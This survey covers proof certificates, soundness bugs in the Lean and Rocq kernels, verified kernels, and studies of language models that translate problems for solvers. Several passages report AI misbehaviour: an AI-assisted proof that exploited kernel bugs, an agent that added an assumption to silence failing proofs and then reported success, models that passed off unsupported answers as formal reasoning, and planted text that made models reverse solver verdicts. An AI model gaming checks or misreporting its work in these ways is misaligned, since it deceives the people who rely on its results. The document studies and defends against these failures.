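No assignment satisfies all four conditions. In the LRAT format, the certificate adds two lines. Line 5 is "*x*", with the hint "1, 2". If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true, and condition 2 would fail. Line 6 is a contradiction, with the hint "5, 3, 4". By line 5, *x* is true, so condition 3 makes *y* true, and condition 4 fails. The hints list the lines to use, in order, so the checker never has to search. The checker is therefore small enough to prove correct, and researchers have done this for several such checkers.

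Certificates are harder to produce when the formulas contain arithmetic or strings. The solver must justify steps that depend on a theory, for example that *x* > 0 and *x* < 0 cannot both hold. It must also justify the simplifications it makes before the search.

The solver cvc5 can write certificates in several formats, according to *Sundance* (2026), which presents a new solver for checking programs. One format, CPC, has a C++ checker called Ethos and a second checker written in Lean. Another format, Alethe, covers fewer theories than CPC. *PICID* (2025) notes that Alethe's checker, Carcara, has no formal proof of correctness. Isabelle/HOL can, however, rebuild Alethe proofs in its own logic.

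Stricter checking confirms fewer of a solver's verdicts. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that turns certificates from the solver cvc5 into Lean proofs, so that users have to trust only the Lean kernel. The tool verified 71% of 21,595 certificates. The checker Ethos verified 98% of a nearly identical set, but its users must also trust a file that defines cvc5's proof rules. Lean-SMT may fail on a certificate because it does not support one of the steps, so a failure does not show that cvc5 was wrong. Some certificates also have gaps that neither program can check.

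Z3's certificates have been harder to check. They contain "black-box" rewriting steps, according to *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025), so a second program cannot follow them in full. In Philipp's project, AI agents extended Z3 to write more detailed certificates and built two verified checkers for them. They tested these on Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs by sending queries to Z3. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. However, the packages were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so it is unknown what share of other people's queries would pass.

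Philipp also found soundness faults in three existing certificate checkers. Another solver produced valid proofs, but they refuted a different problem from the one it was given. A checker can catch this error only if it reads the original input.

Few people use certificates. Writing them slows the solver down and may require switching off some optimisations. *Sundance* notes that program verifiers do not check certificates. A system that sends a language model's formulas to Z3 and reads "unsat" therefore usually relies on Z3 alone.

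### Errors in the kernels of Rocq and Lean

A kernel is much smaller than a solver, and for years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean's. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. Early that year, an AI model helped find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. Paulson attributes several of Rocq's soundness bugs to the way its kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions.

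On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. The kernel omitted a check on one kind of declaration. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only malicious code running in the same process could exploit the bug, and such code already had more direct ways to cheat.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both the Lean kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust.

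The two programs had unrelated bugs. De Moura explains that the kernel did not check part of certain data type definitions, while the old version of nanoda did not check a name. The disproof exploited both omissions. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix within about an hour. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), users of comparator, the recommended tool for suspicious proofs, were also at risk. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the design.

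The fix for nanoda came a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda. Breitner hypothesises that models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the Lean kernel for bugs with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity, which led to six more fixes, mostly for missing or incomplete checks. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, lists three of the six bugs as soundness problems and a fourth as a possible one. One of the bugs could let a false proof pass comparator unless the user had also switched on an external checker.

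### How much a second checker helps

In a comment on the Collatz episode on 30 July, Paulson compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down, then finding that the spare won't start either. Paulson thinks users who care most about soundness should choose HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with very small kernels, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. Paulson's own system, Isabelle, has also had soundness bugs, though few.

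Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all of the mistakes found in Selsam's search. This partly answers the criticism, since Paulson had known of no such case. But people had found these bugs by looking for them, and nobody had yet published a false theorem that only the second checker rejected.

The Collatz disproof also shows why a second checker adds less protection than multiplying error rates suggests. If two kernels each accepted one false proof in a million, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. Independence is a reasonable assumption for honest mistakes, but not for a proof designed to exploit gaps in both programs, as this one was. An attacker still needs both programs to have a gap at the same time, which is harder than finding a single gap, provided that users install updates promptly.

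A fault can also lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes one that the firm found in September with GPT-5.6. The fault was in Lean's code for splitting text and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. It caused the editor to mark a meaningless proof as accepted.

An honest author is unlikely to trigger the Lean kernel bugs by accident, because doing so requires code that bypasses Lean's usual input checks. But an AI agent under pressure to deliver a proof might look for such a bug instead. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, though he has seen publicity stunts made to look that way. This is the experience of one well-placed observer rather than the result of a controlled test.

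However, agents do cheat in simpler ways that don't require a bug in the checker. Philipp cites a coding agent that silenced failing proof steps by adding an assumption and then reported success, and a model that learned to satisfy a program verifier by assuming "False".

### Rechecking a Lean proof

The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks depending on how far a user trusts the author. Each row of the table adds to the protection provided by the rows above it.

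| Check | What it additionally catches |
|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem, or honest bugs in proof-building code |
| `#print axioms` | Unfinished proofs of earlier theorems, and extra axioms |
| `lean4checker` | Code that slips a theorem past the kernel |
| comparator with several kernels | Altered statements, malicious code, and bugs that the kernels do not all share |

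Listing the axioms a proof uses is the easiest way to detect an added assumption. An ordinary Lean proof uses at most three standard axioms: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any other axiom on the list means the proof is unfinished or relies on an extra assumption or the result of a compiled calculation.

Comparator defends against an author who wants to mislead. It builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data before comparing the statements and running the kernels, so the author's code cannot interfere with those checks.

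Comparator cannot make up for a badly designed task. Lean's *Comparator* gives the example of a challenge that asks the submitter to fill in a blank and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to what they wrote. The organiser hopes for "True" or "False", but a submitter can write "the Riemann hypothesis", which makes the proof trivial. Someone therefore has to look at every answer to such a challenge.

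Lean 4.35.0 (October 2026) added the command `lake check`, which exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the `--paranoid` option, it runs the official kernel, four other kernels, and a variant of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

### Verified kernels

Adding kernels makes a shared bug less likely, and proving a kernel correct can rule out a whole class of bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that two of the four additional kernels, con-leche and con-ron, have such proofs. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out a proof of "False".

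The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. It also covers only con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the compiled program, and neither Lean's compiler nor the supporting software has been proved correct. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to share a bug, so a proof that passes both kernels is well protected against compiler bugs.

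This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty proof, but only if the proof happened to exploit the bug or an AI author exploited it deliberately.

Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, so verification has not made checking slower. Breitner's first attempt was a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory while it ran, and the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche avoids that bookkeeping because it was proved correct once, in advance.

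Carneiro's lean4lean is a separate, older effort to verify a checker that closely follows the official kernel. In October, de Moura expected the verification to be finished within a few months. By early December, Breitner had heard rumours that an AI system had finished the theory, but nobody had published it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

These tools had a demanding test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of the primes. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, which says that every zero has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes the point 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Readers therefore had to examine only this short definition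 and the Mathlib definitions behind it, and could leave the kernels to check the 17 million lines.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded the checks as they came in. The table shows their status that evening.

| Check | Result | Time, where recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, on the compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 | |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
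| con-leche, latest version, on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, on the compiled files | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only with a higher step limit | |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined to judge | |
| comparator, full run | Still running | |

The supplied versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one data type in the proof. This was a harmless false negative, and the latest version of con-leche handled that data type. Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem used only the three standard axioms. To rule out a doctored definition, Sutherland compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte.

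The proof compiled with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the text-handling fault that Trail of Bits had found. The editor's marks of approval would therefore have been weak evidence against deliberate cheating. The checks on the exported proof did not depend on those marks, because the export is plain data and nanoda, a Rust program, does not use Lean's text-handling code.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities applied four tests that Xena had set out nine days earlier: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's.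 By then con-ron and several checkers from outside contributors had also accepted the proof.

The checking took about a day, partly because experts had vetted the statement long before. Other famous problems would take more reading. Xena describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The kernels could check a proof of it, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, but people would first have to establish that those definitions describe the right conjecture.

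## Controlled experiments: the model translates and the solver decides

A bug-free solver still gives wrong answers if the formulas it receives are wrong. To measure how often that happens, researchers give language models logic problems with known answers and compare two methods. In one, the model reasons step by step in words (chain of thought). In the other, the model translates the problem into formulas and a solver works out the answer. The comparison shows whether the solver's exact deduction prevents more errors than translation introduces.

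A translation may fail to run, for instance because a bracket is missing. It may run but mean something else, as when the leave rule is translated with "more than 12 months" instead of "at least 12". Or it may run and be faithful. Software can catch a program that doesn't run because it produces an error message, but an unfaithful program that runs produces a verdict that looks like any other.

Most experiments count right answers, because judging faithfulness would require a person to read every formula. An unfaithful translation can still give the right answer, as the rule with "more than 12 months" does about Ana, and on a question with two or three options it will often do so by luck. A faithful translation leads to the right answer as long as the answer key is correct and the solver finishes, so the share of right answers is roughly an upper limit on the share of faithful translations.

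### The systems of 2023

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, used five tests that many later experiments have reused.

| Test | Task | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown, given facts and rules | Computer-generated |
| PrOntoQA | Decide whether a statement about a fictional character is true | Computer-generated |
| LogicalDeduction | Work out an order from clues, such as that of five books on a shelf | Mostly computer-generated |
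| FOLIO | Decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain, given premises | Experts, in natural wording |
| AR-LSAT | Solve analytical puzzles with five answer options | US law school admission tests, 1991–2016 |

The sentences in the first three tests are short and already close to logical formulas, so high scores on them are weak evidence of similar performance on handbooks or statutes.

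Logic-LM's prompt describes the grammar of a formal language and gives a few worked examples that pair each formula with the sentence it translates. The language and the solver depend on the task. For AR-LSAT the solver is Z3, and for FOLIO it is Prover9, an automatic prover for first-order logic. If the solver reports an error, Logic-LM sends the faulty formulas and the error message back to the model, along with examples of common mistakes and how to fix them. This repeats until the formulas run or the system reaches a limit. If they never run, the model answers by chain of thought.

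With GPT-4 and no repair, Logic-LM scored 8 to 12 percentage points higher than chain of thought on four of the five tests. On the fifth, PrOntoQA, it scored 83.2%, below chain of thought's 98.8%.

On AR-LSAT, Logic-LM answered 43.0% of the questions correctly, against 35.1% for chain of thought, but less than half of its correct answers came from the solver. Only 32.6% of GPT-4's programs ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer, so the solver correctly answered 19.6% of the questions. The other correct answers came from the fallback to chain of thought.

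With repair, more of the AR-LSAT programs ran (39.8%), but a slightly smaller share of those that ran were right (58.8%). By these figures, only about half of the additional programs gave the right answer. Error messages identify syntax errors in a formula, not misstatements of the problem, so after this kind of repair some programs that had failed with an error run and give a wrong answer instead.

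*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has the model translate each problem into first-order logic ten times. The system discards translations with syntax errors, runs Prover9 on the rest and takes a majority vote. On 360 ProofWriter problems, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with LINC, about 26 points more than with chain of thought. On FOLIO, it scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference that was not statistically significant.

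LINC and chain of thought had similar totals on FOLIO but made different errors. When LINC returned "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, against 81% for chain of thought. But it found only 60% of the true and false conclusions, against 75%. This happened because the translations lost information much more often than they added any. One problem stated that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. The model never wrote down that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that he gained knowledge. In another problem, the model packed a politician's nationality and party into a single name, so the prover could not derive that he was German. Both are false negatives. In this kind of logic, a missing premise can leave a right claim undecided but cannot let the prover derive a wrong one.

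At least one of the two methods failed on 74 of the FOLIO problems, but both failed on only 21. Olausson and colleagues found that 16 of those 21 were ambiguous or incorrectly specified. The methods therefore complement each other, and a disagreement between them is a useful warning.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the third system, *SatLM*, which used Z3 for tasks ranging from word problems to family relations. They compared it with chain of thought and with a method in which the model writes a Python program to calculate the answer. Such a program has to contain the steps of the solution, whereas SatLM's formulas only have to state the problem. On school arithmetic problems that require several equations, SatLM scored 69.4%, chain of thought 46.5% and the Python method 43.4%. On a broader set of school arithmetic problems, where the text often suggests the order of the steps, SatLM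 and the Python method scored about the same.

Ye and colleagues also separated the benefit of writing equations from the benefit of solving them exactly. When the model wrote the equations and then solved them in words, it scored 54.5% on the harder problems, 8 points more than with ordinary chain of thought. Using Z3 to solve the equations added another 15 points. When the model had to answer immediately after writing the equations, it scored only 26.6%. In LINC's controls, too, writing formulas did not help a model that then had to guess the verdict.

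Z3 can also detect some translations that run but cannot be right. The formulas may contradict each other, so that no solution exists, or they may allow several answers to a question that should have only one, which means the translation left something out. SatLM declines to answer in both cases. On the harder arithmetic problems, it gave wrong answers to 20.6% of the questions, compared with 52.5% for the Python method, which has no such checks.

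The table divides the solver's results into three groups, as percentages of all questions. The Logic-LM figures exclude answers produced by chain of thought and are calculated from the reported shares of programs that ran and that were right.

| System and test | No usable verdict | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM with GPT-4, AR-LSAT | 67.4 | 13.0 | 19.6 |
| The same, after repair | 60.2 | 16.4 | 23.4 |
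| Logic-LM with GPT-4, FOLIO | 20.1 | 15.7 | 64.2 |
| The same, after repair | 14.2 | 17.2 | 68.6 |
| SatLM, harder arithmetic | 10.0 | 20.6 | 69.4 |
| SatLM, family relations | 24.0 | 7.7 | 68.3 |

Nearly all the failures in the table are translation failures, because the solver's deduction is exact. The exceptions are questions where the solver ran out of time or the answer key was wrong.

### Stronger models and longer problems

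The models of 2023 reasoned poorly in words, which made the solver look good by comparison. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) repeated the comparison with four strong models from 2025. Each model had one attempt, with no repair and no voting, and a translation that did not run counted as a random guess.

The solver's advantage had almost disappeared. Averaged over ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction, the solver's effect ranged from a loss of 0.25 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to a gain of 0.63 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 and DeepSeek's reasoning model in between. Every model scored 100% on PrOntoQA with both methods. On LogicalDeduction, the solver method was slightly worse for all four, mostly because the models made mistakes in translation.

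These tests can no longer show whether a solver helps, because there is almost no room for improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore generated harder problems that need up to 17 steps of deduction. The solver method and chain of thought were nearly equal up to five steps, both with accuracy above 90%. Beyond that, the solver method led by 5 percentage points at 6–9 steps, 8 at 10–13 and 14 at 14–17. Its accuracy on the longest problems was 76.7% of its accuracy on the shortest ones, compared with 62.2% for chain of thought.

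The solver method also got worse as problems got longer, though for a different reason. Z3 carries out long deductions reliably, but a longer problem has more sentences to translate, and the model has to use the same name for the same property every time. Chain of thought failed mainly through wrong inferences and misread premises. Adding more irrelevant rules also reduced its accuracy more, from 83.0% to 77.0%, compared with a drop from 86.7% to 83.7% for the solver method.

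Wang and colleagues removed any generated problem on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's. This filter caught badly worded problems, but it probably also removed some that are hard to solve in words, so the true gap may be larger. However, newer models may reason reliably over more than five steps, in which case a solver would start to help only on problems with more steps.

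With a solver, smaller open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), such as Qwen3 and the largest Gemma 3, also came close to GPT-5 on the standard tests. Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters often wrote formulas that did not run. The small versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed completely, because they kept working through the problem in words when the prompt asked for formulas. As models grow, the main problem shifts from formulas that do not run to formulas that run but misstate the problem they were meant to express.

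Results depend heavily on how the translation is set up. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write SMT-LIB for Z3 directly. On ProofWriter, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored 40.6% when it answered in words and 75.4% with Z3, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 94.2% to 49.4%. On FOLIO, all five models did worse with Z3, and o3-mini fell from 94.5% to 50.0%.

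By contrast, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 98.6% on ProofWriter with a solver in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The model wrote ordinary first-order logic, and a fixed program converted it into the solver's language. The experiments also used different solvers and questions, and perhaps different versions of the model, so they do not isolate the cause of the gap. But the gap is almost 50 points, so a low score with a solver may reflect the prompt and the formal language as much as the model's understanding of the problem.

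### Discarding bad translations

A system can guard against an unreliable translation by producing several and discarding those that show signs of error. In *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the model drafts 20 plans in words. Each plan lists the objects in the problem, the values they can take and the formula that each sentence requires. The model then writes one program per plan and can try to repair it up to twice. The system keeps a program only if exactly one answer option passes the solver's test, then chooses the answer by a vote among the programs it kept.

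Most of the improvement came from the filter. On AR-LSAT with GPT-4, 20 programs scored 45.1% without the filter and 78.4% with it. Going from 10 to 20 programs without the filter added less than one point, because many of the additional programs were contradictory or ambiguous. The filter rejected every program for 8.3% of the questions, and the vote was wrong on about 13%. All 20 programs come from the same model, so most of them can contain the same misreading, which a vote cannot correct.

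This method can take up to 80 calls to the model for a single question. It also relies on the exam format, which guarantees exactly one right option, and a handbook gives no such guarantee. Under the leave rule as first translated, neither "Ben may take leave" nor "Ben may not" follows, which is correct under the plain "if" reading. A filter that accepted only translations with exactly one answer would discard this one.

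Newer models benefit less from Draft-and-Prune. With 10 programs per question, it raised GLM-4-plus's score on AR-LSAT from 49.1% to 80.0% and DeepSeek-R1's from 83.0% to 93.8%. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% when reasoning in words and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune. In 2023, two-thirds of the programs GPT-4 wrote for this test did not run. By early 2026, an open model could solve nearly all of the test without a solver.

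Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, check each rule separately by trying it on concrete cases. One AR-LSAT puzzle is about technicians who repair radios, televisions and video recorders, and one of its rules is that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model can easily choose the wrong quantifier. In SMT-LIB, with the declarations left out, the two versions look like this:

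```
; wrong: at least one type is not repaired by both
(assert (exists ((m Machine))
  (not (and (repairs stacy m) (repairs yolanda m)))))

; right: no type is repaired by both
(assert (forall ((m Machine))
  (not (and (repairs stacy m) (repairs yolanda m)))))
```

The model also writes one case that the rule allows and one that it forbids. In the allowed case, Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, and both versions permit this. In the forbidden case, both repair televisions:

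```
(assert (and (repairs stacy tv) (repairs yolanda tv)))
```

Z3 correctly returns "unsat" for the right version but returns "sat" for the wrong one, because the two technicians may still differ on radios. The failed case reveals the error, and the system can return it to the model as a hint for repair that, unlike a syntax error, concerns what the formula means.

With GPT-4, this method scored 71.3% on AR-LSAT. For 21.7% of the questions, every case passed and the system marked its answer as verified. Of these verified answers, 94% matched the official key, and all were right after corrections to faulty questions. Because there were only about 50 of them, this result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. On ProofWriter, where the wording is simpler, the system verified 75.2% of its answers.

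Raza and Milic-Frayling acknowledge that this check gives no formal guarantee. Two cases per rule can miss an error at a boundary. For the leave rule, a natural forbidden case is someone with 14 months' service, not on probation, who may not take leave. This case contradicts both "at least 12" and "more than 12", so it cannot distinguish them; only a case with exactly 12 months would. The same model also writes both the rule and the cases, so it can repeat a misreading, as in round-trip translation.

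### Disagreement as a warning

Another approach is to keep all the translations and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. Ganguly and colleagues tested 25 such measures, scoring each by its AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words were poor predictors, scoring 0.52 to 0.70 across four tests for DeepSeek-V3, the only model that provided them. Agreement among Z3's verdicts on several translations of the same problem was a somewhat better predictor, scoring 0.62 to 0.74 across four combinations of model and test.

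Ganguly and colleagues got the best results by measuring how much the grammatical constructions varied across the SMT-LIB programs that a model wrote. As a predictor of wrong answers, this variation had an AUROC of 0.93 for o3-mini on ProofWriter, but 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on the same test. Even the high figure is very uncertain. AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one, and the scores reported for o3-mini on ProofWriter are all multiples of 1/186 or 1/198, which fits a sample of roughly a hundred questions with only two wrong answers.

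A combination of measures, trained to predict errors, scored between 0.76 and 0.99 and did better than most single measures. Choosing the right single measure required first testing it on the model and the kind of text in question. Disagreement can help people decide which translations to read first, but they still need to read those that show agreement.

### Contracts instead of puzzles

Few experiments have used real documents, which leave much unsaid. *Know Your Limits*, by Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, uses clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a claim, and the task is to decide whether the claim follows from the clause, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

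They first had to relabel the examples, because the original labels reflected how a lawyer would read the clause. Under the strict definition that a solver uses, 89 examples moved from "follows" or "contradicts" to "neutral", and only 18 moved the other way. For example, one clause covers all disclosed information, regardless of the form of disclosure. Most readers would conclude that this includes spoken information, but the strict label is "neutral", because the clause never states that speech is a form of disclosure. Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of the labels. They mostly disagreed about whether a claim followed from the clause or needed an additional assumption.

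The experiment then compared several methods. In the first, the model classified the example directly. In two others, it translated the clause and the claim into formulas, and then either the model or Z3 decided what followed from them. The last two columns of the table give the share of all examples in which a method accepted a neutral claim as following from the clause. All figures are percentages.

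| Model | Direct answer, accuracy | Model reasons over formulas, accuracy | Z3 decides, accuracy | Wrongly accepted, direct answer | Wrongly accepted, Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 20.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 12.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 25.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 30.4 | 11.3 |

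Z3 had the lowest accuracy of the three methods for every model except Claude. For DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, it did no better than always answering "neutral", which would have scored 48%. But it more than halved these false positives for every model. Z3 is therefore a poor choice here for someone who wants the best guess, but someone who wants few unsupported claims to get through might accept its many undecided cases.

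A model can beat Z3 on formulas that the model itself wrote, because Z3 can only use what the formulas state. The model also recognises the words in the names and can fill a gap in the translation from its general knowledge of contracts. It then often reaches the expected label, but not by deduction from the formulas. *Know Your Limits* uses the term "scope laundering" for answers that a model presents as the result of formal reasoning although they conflict with what Z3 derives. All five models did this, so a derivation that looks formal is no substitute for running the solver.

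The model also invented assumptions in its translations. One clause requires a party to return all materials on request, and the claim to be checked is that the party may keep some confidential information afterwards. The model added permissions and obligations that the clause does not mention. The prompt had asked it to write down the assumptions that a legal context implies, and some of these are needed to reach any useful conclusion. But an invented premise is more dangerous than a missing one, because it can make a wrong claim follow.

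### Checking the steps of an argument

A system can translate the model's own reasoning as well as the problem, and check each step. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) does this with Z3. It turns each step into a formula and tests it against everything established so far. The step passes if the formula follows, and is a contradiction if the formula's negation follows. If neither follows, a model looks for a missing premise in the source document or in common sense, and Z3 tests whether the step follows with that premise added.

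Suppose a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. In the question, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, Bob. The model first infers that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from the birth year alone, so the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, which gives 2023 − 2005 = 18. The next step, that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, follows from the rule. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then needs no further premise.

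If the model had written "at most 15", the same premise would not have supported the step, and the system would have had to find another premise or mark the step as ungrounded. A person who answered only the final question would not notice the mistake, because Charlie qualifies either way. The system has a separate label, "untranslatable", for steps it cannot express in SMT-LIB.

Feng and colleagues tested this on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column gives the share of arguments that reached the right final answer, counting only those in which every step passed.

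| Test | All answers right | Arguments that passed | Right among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| US tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |
| Biomedical questions | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |

The check was informative on the artificial puzzles but much less so on the biomedical questions, where passing it raised the chance of a right answer by only about 3 percentage points. Most arguments about real texts failed the check, often because the system could not translate or support some step, so failure is not good evidence that the answer is wrong.

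A language model supplies the added premises, and Z3 tests only whether they are consistent with the earlier statements and strong enough to support the step. A false premise such as "The sky is purple" could pass both tests, so a second model call judges whether each premise is acceptable. In the tax-law test, it accepted 83.9% of the common-sense premises and 93.5% of those attributed to the source text. The solver guarantees only that the argument is valid given the listed premises. The list is still useful because a person can read a few plain sentences faster than they can reconstruct a whole argument.

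### Retelling the verdict

After the solver finishes, many systems ask a language model to explain the result to the user. No certificate covers this second translation, from the formal verdict back into words. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) measured how often it goes wrong. They gave five open models small formulas and Z3's verdicts, which they had confirmed with a separate check, and asked each model to report the conclusion.

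In neutral conditions, four of the models always reported the verified verdict correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. In a related test where the user's prompt pushed for the opposite answer, Llama contradicted the verdict 62% of the time, Qwen 2.5 23% and Gemma 3 17%, while gpt-oss never did.

Text from untrusted sources had a worse effect. A system that reads documents or web pages may pass some of their content to the model along with the solver's verdict, and an attacker can plant misleading statements there. With such statements present, the five models reversed the conclusion in 61% of trials on average. A prompt warning them not to trust the additional text reduced this to 14%, but attacks written with that warning in mind were more successful. In more than half of the reversals, the model repeated the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. Software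 that only checks whether the verdict appears in the answer would miss these cases.

Huang and Deng tested models with at most 20 billion parameters on artificial formulas, so the rates may be quite different for larger models. But the remedy they recommend does not depend on the model. Ordinary software should use a fixed rule to convert the solver's verdict into the conclusion the user reads, for example by printing "this follows from the policy" when the negated claim is "unsat". The language model can still write an explanation, but it no longer decides the answer.

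## Controlled experiments: the model writes the proof and the proof assistant judges it

When a model writes proofs of a fixed formal statement instead of translating a problem into formal language, the proof assistant rejects faulty proofs, so the model's mistakes do not lead to wrong answers. These experiments therefore measure how many statements a model can prove and what resources it needs.

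### The loop

The work starts from a Lean file that contains the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. This one says that the square of an odd number is odd:

```
theorem odd_square (k : Nat) :
    ∃ m, (2*k + 1) * (2*k + 1) = 2*m + 1 := by
  sorry
```

The model replaces `sorry` with a proposal:

```
  refine ⟨2*k*k + k, ?_⟩
  ring
```

The instruction `ring` proves equations that follow from the ordinary rules of algebra. Here it fails, and Lean returns the unsolved goal, which amounts to 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 4*k*² + 2*k* + 1. The right-hand side is too small by 2*k*, so *m* must be larger by *k*. The model changes the first line to `refine ⟨2*k*k + 2*k, ?_⟩`, `ring` succeeds, and the kernel accepts the proof.

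*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple version of this loop, built at Meta. The model edits a file, and Lean compiles every edit and returns the errors and open goals. The model can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of a proof. When it submits the file, a program similar to comparator checks the proof against the original statement. After a rejection, another model call summarises what has worked and what has failed, and the next round starts from that summary. Successful attempts took as many as 1,123 rounds and as long as 95 hours.

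### Verdicts as a training reward

Lean's verdicts can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, without human grading. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), the model writes a group of proofs for the same statement, Lean checks each one, and the training program compares each proof's reward with the rest of the group. Suppose a valid proof gets a reward of 1 and any other gets −1, and Lean accepts two proofs out of eight. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the accepted proofs a score of about +1.7 and the rejected ones about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that statement.

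The choice of problems therefore matters. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) left out statements that the starting model proved too easily or could not prove at all. Over about 1,000 training steps, the share of proofs that Lean accepted rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The number of calls to Lean and other tools fell from about 15 per attempt to about 10.

### AlphaProof

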